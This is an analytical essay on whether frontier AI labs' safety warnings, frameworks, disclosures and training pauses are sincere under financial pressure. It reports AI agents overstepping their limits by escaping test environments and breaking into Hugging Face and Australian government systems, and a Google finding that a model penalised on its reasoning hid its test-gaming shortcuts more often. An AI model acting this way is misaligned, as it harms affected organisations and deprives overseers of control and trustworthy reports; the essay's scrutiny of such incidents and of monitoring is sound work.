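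Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos was unusually capable and had found a very large number of real flaws, but it overstated how many were serious. It made the announcement in the same spring that it signed its Google and Amazon contracts, eight weeks before it submitted its draft prospectus. If the need for money caused gross exaggeration, that exaggeration should have appeared in this announcement, but the overstatement was moderate, and Anthropic itself published the first figures that revealed it.

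### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

OpenAI's Sam Altman had a different objection, calling Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Amodei had repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. An employer who hears that AI can replace workers may well decide to buy it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it may lose fewer sales by frightening the public than a company that depends on consumers would.

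The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In its view, their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage governments to race against China, and draw attention away from evidence that the technology is not worth the investment. This argument is about the effects of the warnings, so it could be right even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

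Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos uncritically. The claims were good publicity, but the British tests and the Firefox repairs showed that the capability was real. Officials who dismissed the warning because it helped Anthropic would have ignored a genuine threat.

Defenders of the labs reply that warnings are a risky way to advertise. A company that says its product could help criminals break into hospitals invites governments to restrict it, and Anthropic lists political backlash among the risks to its shareholders. Critics answer that established labs may benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. That is plausible for paperwork and testing requirements, but much less so for a rule that delays the most powerful models, because it would mostly hurt the leading labs.

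Anthropic has also lost business by being cautious. It lost government contracts by refusing some military uses, and it gave up sales of Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page safety report was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't offering for sale. Anthropic may have given up fewer sales than it seems, because it has been short of computers and might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway.

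The warnings are also much older than the spending. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Contracts signed years later cannot have caused either warning. Early warnings could still have helped OpenAI, which needed donors and staff from the start. Such fears can also be exaggerated. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

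Public alarm may even threaten the infrastructure that the labs are paying for. Axios reports that opponents blocked or delayed 48 American data-centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, in 2025. A lab that needs many more data centres has a reason to calm the public. Altman's complaint about fear fits that incentive, although he may also believe it.

### How to tell a warning from an advertisement

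Whether a warning proves accurate does not show whether the lab was sincere, because a lab can be honestly mistaken or can issue a cynical warning that turns out to be right. A warning may also prevent the harm it predicts. If developers fix their software in time and no wave of attacks follows, critics will say the danger was invented. The lab's behaviour around the warning is better evidence of its sincerity.

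| What to observe | If the warning is mainly advertising | If it is mainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests find less danger than the lab claimed | The lab keeps using the old figure | The lab publishes the lower figure promptly |
| A danger makes the model look unreliable or weak | The lab rarely mentions it | The lab gives it as much attention as flattering dangers |
| A new rule would cost the lab more than its competitors | The lab opposes it | The lab supports it, or objects only to details |
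| The lab speaks privately to staff and officials | It sounds less worried than in public | It sounds at least as worried |
| The lab has spare computers and a dangerous model to sell | It sells the model | It still holds the model back |

Anthropic did fairly well on the first test. It published the 62.4% figure itself, about six weeks after the 89% figure, although it still presented the update as a success. On the second test, its admission to investors that it may become worse at measuring alignment counts in its favour.

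The timing of a warning is much less informative. A cynical lab would have announced Mythos in April because it was about to sell shares, but a sincere lab would also have announced it then, because the model was ready and the flaws needed fixing.

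## What labs' safety documents disclose, and how they have changed

A lab's safety promises are easier to compare over time than its warnings, because each lab publishes its safety framework in dated versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models neared a dangerous limit. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the labs' own documents largely support its claim. The reasons the labs give there for the changes have little to do with computing costs.

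### OpenAI gives itself room to adjust

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its framework, promising not to release any model that it rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced this rule in April 2025. OpenAI now rates a model's capability before safeguards, and it can release a model with "high" capability if it judges the safeguards good enough. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the earlier pledge but slightly overstated the difference, since a very capable model with excellent safeguards could also have counted as medium risk under the old rule.

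A new clause drew more criticism. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The announcement is the only one of these conditions that outsiders can easily check, and OpenAI does not seem to have made one.

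Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the new framework as part of a race to the bottom. The clause could contribute to one if every lab adopted it, because each could then loosen its safeguards until it was only slightly safer than the least safe lab. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the new version also required fewer tests of models retrained for particular purposes, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. The omission is a clearer failure of transparency than the clause, which OpenAI explained publicly.

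During 2026 OpenAI added safeguards that its framework did not require. In August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI seems not to have published a replacement by early December.

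OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which its models could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all such work on its strongest models. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a lab spending $5 billion on that activity would need about $1 billion more to monitor it. The new requirement is evidence against the prediction that a lab burning cash will cut safety work that outsiders cannot see, although only OpenAI can confirm how much it spends on monitoring.

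OpenAI's safety staffing is harder to judge. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Readers would not have to choose between the two accounts if labs published how many people they assign to this work.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

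### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and presented it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are among the recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

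The policy's main argument is that if one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive put the argument more bluntly, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

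When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also described three practical problems. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which concluded that the highest standard of security against theft by foreign states was "currently not possible".

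In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will use its decision as an excuse. A pause would also have signalled danger more convincingly than a written report can, because it would have been costly. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Since 2024, a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that it is better for Anthropic to admit the limits of a promise than to leave one in its policy that it will not honour.

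They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason to decide that its models had not crossed it. Large computing contracts would strengthen that incentive by making idle computers more expensive. Spending commitments could plausibly distort a safety claim in this way, but the incentive is also an argument for the revision, because Anthropic can now report a crossing without having to stop.

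Infrastructure bills could have contributed to the change, since Anthropic announced a funding round in the same month and signed its Google and Amazon contracts that spring. But the promises Anthropic kept don't fit this explanation as well. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a similar model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Its computers would cost just as much in those situations, so keeping the promises suggests that it worried more about being overtaken than about its bills. However, neither situation is likely to arise soon, so the promises place little burden on Anthropic. Anthropic has also said that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

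Labs were also loosening their frameworks before the largest contracts. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest allowed gap between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter gap had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also admitted then that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic (2026) lists the changes). In May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by a security standard it was about to adopt. These changes could also reflect commercial pressure, but not pressure from contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed.

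### Moving the threshold

A lab can also weaken a promise by changing the threshold at which it applies. Anthropic's policy used to require the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the danger from any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. The 2026 version drops that threshold. The remaining one is met only if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

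Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at double the usual rate. If computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective each year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, which makes training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall rate has to rise. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its usual rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate compared with what it would have been.

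Four months after Anthropic moved the line in July, it warned investors that it might soon cross the new one. This suggests that the change gained the company little, even if the aim was to avoid crossing the line.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold is higher. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the "critical" level applies only after progress has run at five times its earlier speed for several months, by which time about three years' worth of progress could have accumulated. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated. The second objection is more serious, because a precise threshold is of little use if only the lab can tell whether a model has crossed it.

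Several labs have tightened their frameworks in places. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its independent trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A July update requires the company to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report, but also lets it show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

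The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally. But the institute could not tell which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta has published a more detailed framework that covers loss of control. The institute was much harsher on xAI. It found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

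Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could pay for AI largely with profits from their other businesses when they wrote most of these rules. Yet they weakened their pause promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Competition affects all four companies, so it explains the weaker promises better than a shortage of cash does.

### System cards that arrived late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. The company called the early release experimental, although anyone could use it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August.

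These delays do not correspond to the size of a lab's bills or its need for cash. Google was one of the richest companies in the world, while Anthropic, which depended on investors, usually published long system cards on the day of release. All three late or missing cards came during intense competition, and a lab that publishes its card late can release a model as soon as the product is ready.

The evidence for 2026 is patchier. Since January, a California law has required large labs to publish a safety report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's or xAI's could now be illegal. Anthropic went further in April, when it published a 244-page report on Mythos without making the model generally available.

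But a system card published with a release no longer covers some of the most serious risks. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and some of OpenAI's other known incidents happened during training and testing. Anthropic's new risk reports address part of this problem. The company must publish one every three to six months, and must analyse an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model already covered in a report. Williams and Freund consider these reports a real improvement, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

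### What the transparency scores measure

Two groups regularly score the labs. One, made up of researchers at Stanford and other universities, runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how people use their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

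Part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index, which added harder questions and several secretive companies. Participation also matters. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, filed their own reports, while the researchers compiled reports for Anthropic, xAI and four others. In the 2024 edition, companies' reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, so Anthropic might have gained several points by filing its own report.

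The Future of Life Institute's index concentrates on safety. Seven experts grade each company in six areas, based on 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. Since the previous edition, four companies' overall grades have fallen, one has risen and three have stayed the same. Some of these changes are tiny. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that would have kept it at C+. xAI fell from D to F.

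Of the areas the institute grades, information sharing is the most relevant to safety transparency, but two of its ten indicators concern the institute's own projects. Companies earn marks on one by answering the institute's survey and on the other by endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A lab could be open about its test results and still lose marks on both.

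The table compares the scores with the commitments of the four companies for which a total is available. The third column shows each commitment divided by annual revenue. For OpenAI and Anthropic, annual revenue is four times third-quarter revenue; for Meta and Alphabet, it is 2025 revenue.

| Company | Commitments | Multiple of annual revenue | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
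|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $856bn, projected | About 21 | 35 | 2.28 | B- |
| Anthropic | $900.9bn | About 13 | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
| Meta | Over $800bn | About 4 | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alphabet (Google) | Over $1tn | About 2.5 | 41 | 2.01 | B- |

The labs with the largest obligations do not disclose the least. Of the four labs compared, OpenAI and Anthropic have by far the heaviest commitments for their size and the two best safety scores, while Meta has the smallest total commitments and the worst scores. The Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral, which rank at the bottom of the safety index, are much smaller than any of the four.

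This is weak evidence that commitments do no harm, though. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match with the thesis would happen by chance about one time in 24. The scores also predate most of the commitment figures, which come from the second half of 2026. Anthropic's high scores don't show how open it would have been if it had committed less money.

Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems. All four scored lower on the transparency index in 2025 than in 2024, as their spending rose, but the 2025 questions were also harder. Meta's score fell the furthest, from 60 to 31, while Anthropic's fell from 51 to 46. If a need for investors' money were the main cause, Anthropic's score should have fallen further than Meta's.

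Stanford HAI, which publicised the results, attributes the wide range of scores to individual companies' priorities, since industry-wide incentives would affect every company. This does not rule out financial pressure, because debts and contracts also differ between companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large labs score in the middle because a very low score would embarrass them and a very high one would bring them little benefit.

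A company's customers may matter more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates companies that sell mainly to businesses as considerably more open than the rest. On questions about how they built their models, they scored about five times as many points. This fits Tsoy's prediction that business customers will pay for safety that affects them. But there were only four such companies, and IBM's score of 95 accounts for much of their lead.

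### Labs that reported their own failures

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but it had taken months to discover and disclose them. Regulators and customers are alarmed when an agent enters systems without permission. If a disclosure is most convincing when it pleases nobody, as suggested earlier, these reports are fairly good evidence of candour.

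The best-documented case also shows how slow the process could be. On 18 June an OpenAI model gained access to four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) sets out the dates, mostly from reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Australia's prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

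If OpenAI's account is right, it took about 58 of the 84 days to discover what had happened and about 26 more to send the email. The first delay was a failure of monitoring rather than of disclosure. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes the incident as the latest of several that OpenAI had missed for months. Underspending on monitoring may have contributed, which would be the kind of hidden saving that Stein's model predicts. But OpenAI may just not have expected its models to do this.

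The 26-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a complete account and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It published a good deal about safety during those weeks. One day after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, it had announced this publicly (OpenAI), and *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI therefore took one day to disclose a danger that also advertised the model's power, but nearly four weeks to tell the victim of an embarrassing failure. Investigations take longer than announcements, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits what the theory of two audiences predicts for a lab that needs investors.

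The Australian government was also slow, according to officials' emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff read the email on 11 September, informed the country's cybersecurity agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd.

One lab's disclosure can also prompt another's. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. This fits Dye's model of disclosure, since it is now widely known that labs can search their records for such incidents.

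Google described a different kind of failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026. AI models sometimes take shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, and researchers can often catch them by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally applied to this written reasoning a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the drop did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

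Google used the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the admission supported its own policy. But it had little to gain commercially from publishing the mistake, and doing so may help competitors avoid it. The disclosure shows that a company with over $1 trillion of commitments can publish an embarrassing result. Alphabet has large profits from other businesses, however, and a company short of cash might not do the same.

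### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

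Most kinds of critical incident covered by that duty involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although a model that deceives its developer to escape control can also qualify. The breach in Australia harmed nobody physically, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it to California. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives labs a way to show they comply. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Labs send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so European officials may know far more than the public.

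The three systems treat false statements differently.

| Law | False safety statements | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a lab follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and in good faith | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Penalises false statements as well as missing reports | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
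| European Union, AI Act | Penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator's requests for information | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

The American fines are trivial for a large lab. A $1 million fine equals about seven minutes of Anthropic's obligations for the coming year, which average $194 million a day. The European maximum would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, based on its third-quarter revenue. Securities law could cost it far more than either, up to $22.5 billion in the earlier example of a misleading prospectus. A publicly traded lab could therefore lose much more money by misleading its shareholders about safety than by misleading the public.

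California's rule may also encourage labs to promise less, because they can be held only to commitments they have made. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, so legal caution is another possible reason for the change. This explanation is not especially strong, because Anthropic does not give legal caution as a reason and publishes a separate framework to meet its legal duties.

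Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. No fine under any of these laws seems to have become public.

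## When labs released, delayed or paused, and how markets reacted

A lab can lose customers by holding back a model, so its decisions about when to train, test and release models are better evidence of its priorities than its published promises. The evidence from 2025 suggested that labs were rushing. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very large infrastructure commitments for their size, both stopped some of their most important training.

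### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to check new models for dangers, down from several months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some of those testing o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week.

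One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it was confident in its methods. This answer is reasonable for standard tests, in which a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but less convincing for open-ended testing, in which experts have to think of new ways to misuse a model.

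The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Urgent bills are a less obvious explanation, because OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier and did not sign some of its largest computing contracts until later that year. Bills could still have played a part, since investors were due to pay most of that money later and some of it depended on OpenAI changing its legal structure.

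Labs do not routinely publish how long they test a model, so there is little evidence for 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. It began releasing the model a few days before 8 September, according to Fortune (2026), so the extra testing and security work before release took about a month at most. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither interval is comparable with GPT-4's six months, because both labs had begun testing before their announcements.

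### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart.

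OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Its largest planned run and many uses of Astra stayed on hold after that. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so the pause did little to interrupt sales.

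OpenAI used the time to isolate its models more strictly from the internet and its other systems, and test those barriers with simulated attacks. It also expanded its monitoring. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are now supposed to stop the activity.

OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and it kept that promise. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to delay the model's release, but OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Outsiders learned of the two-week pause only on 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense.

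The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when an internal research model left a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

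Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

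OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted six days from the announcement, or at most 11 from the escape. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI held its annual developers' conference on 29 September, during the pause, and no release date seems to have changed.

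OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with more work on alignment. Unlike many participants in the sunk-cost experiments, OpenAI abandoned something it had already paid for. But it did not publish the cost, and if the run had barely begun, abandoning it would have wasted little money.

Outsiders can check little of this. Reuters reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

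### Anthropic's partial freeze and six-week delay

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions on real systems during tests. In response, the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of the training, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Like OpenAI, Anthropic announced the pause only after much of it was over, and did not link the pause to any release date.

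Anthropic also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts a person. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

The staff transfers may be better evidence than the pause. In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security conditions before returning. The transfers began about three months before the July incidents became public, in the same spring that Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts. Anthropic cut visible product work, whereas Stein's model predicts that a company under financial pressure will cut hidden safety work. But Anthropic also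 had a commercial reason to improve security, since a thief who copied its models could use them without paying.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

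According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, off the teams that build its models.

News reports differed on what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But the passage announcing the six-week delay mentions only pretraining, which comes months before a release. The delay will probably push back the next model, but Anthropic had not published a date for it.

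The timing counts strongly against the thesis. Anthropic sold its shares in November, when the thesis predicts that a lab would be most eager to look fast and successful. Yet Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, and that safety measures could slow its progress and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the delay that Amodei announced two weeks later. Securities law did not require the delay, though it may have required Anthropic to disclose it.

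### Were the pauses expensive?

OpenAI said that its new security measures had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. The only published estimate covers just the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune this computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, so even $15 million was little more than three hours' revenue. The delay to research probably cost far more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

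Pausing training also frees computers for other work, and both labs were short of them. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing subscribers using Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If a pause freed enough capacity for 100,000 more of these subscribers, OpenAI would gain $20 million a month. Anthropic could have saved about $5.4 million a day by using freed capacity to replace a tenth of its short-term purchases. Not all training computers are suitable for serving customers, but the shortage made pausing cheaper than the size of the labs' contracts suggests.

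Even if 30% of Anthropic's capacity had stood idle for the six weeks, as in the earlier calculation, the company would have wasted about $2.4 billion, or less than 2% of the cash and short-term investments it held in September.

The greater harm from a delay, with or without computing contracts, is losing ground to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a lab's three-month lead if its competitors kept working.

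The pauses therefore rule out the simplest version of the thesis, that a lab with enormous bills cannot afford to stop. They are much weaker evidence that a lab would make a large sacrifice for safety, because most were short or partial and all of them left existing products on sale. All except the November delay and the earliest staff transfers also came after damaging publicity. Some observers credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development.

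The pauses could also have been useful to the labs. Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Verifiable pacing would also improve the evidence, because an outside evaluator could confirm what had stopped and for how long.

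### Proposals to slow everyone down

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

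- Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

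Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported the call. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Altman had already written, after OpenAI's first pause, that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government could block the training or release of a model that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit would make every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the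 next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan on the same day. The Next Web reported that they wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

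### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but argued that the industry should not police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

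The design of the rules would determine who benefits. If every lab has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader is less likely to be overtaken. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives labs a reason to accept it and others a reason to be suspicious. A ceiling on ability would let competitors catch up while the leader waited at the limit. Altman and Brockman's plan would therefore suit a lab that had fallen behind better than a leading lab trying to protect its position.

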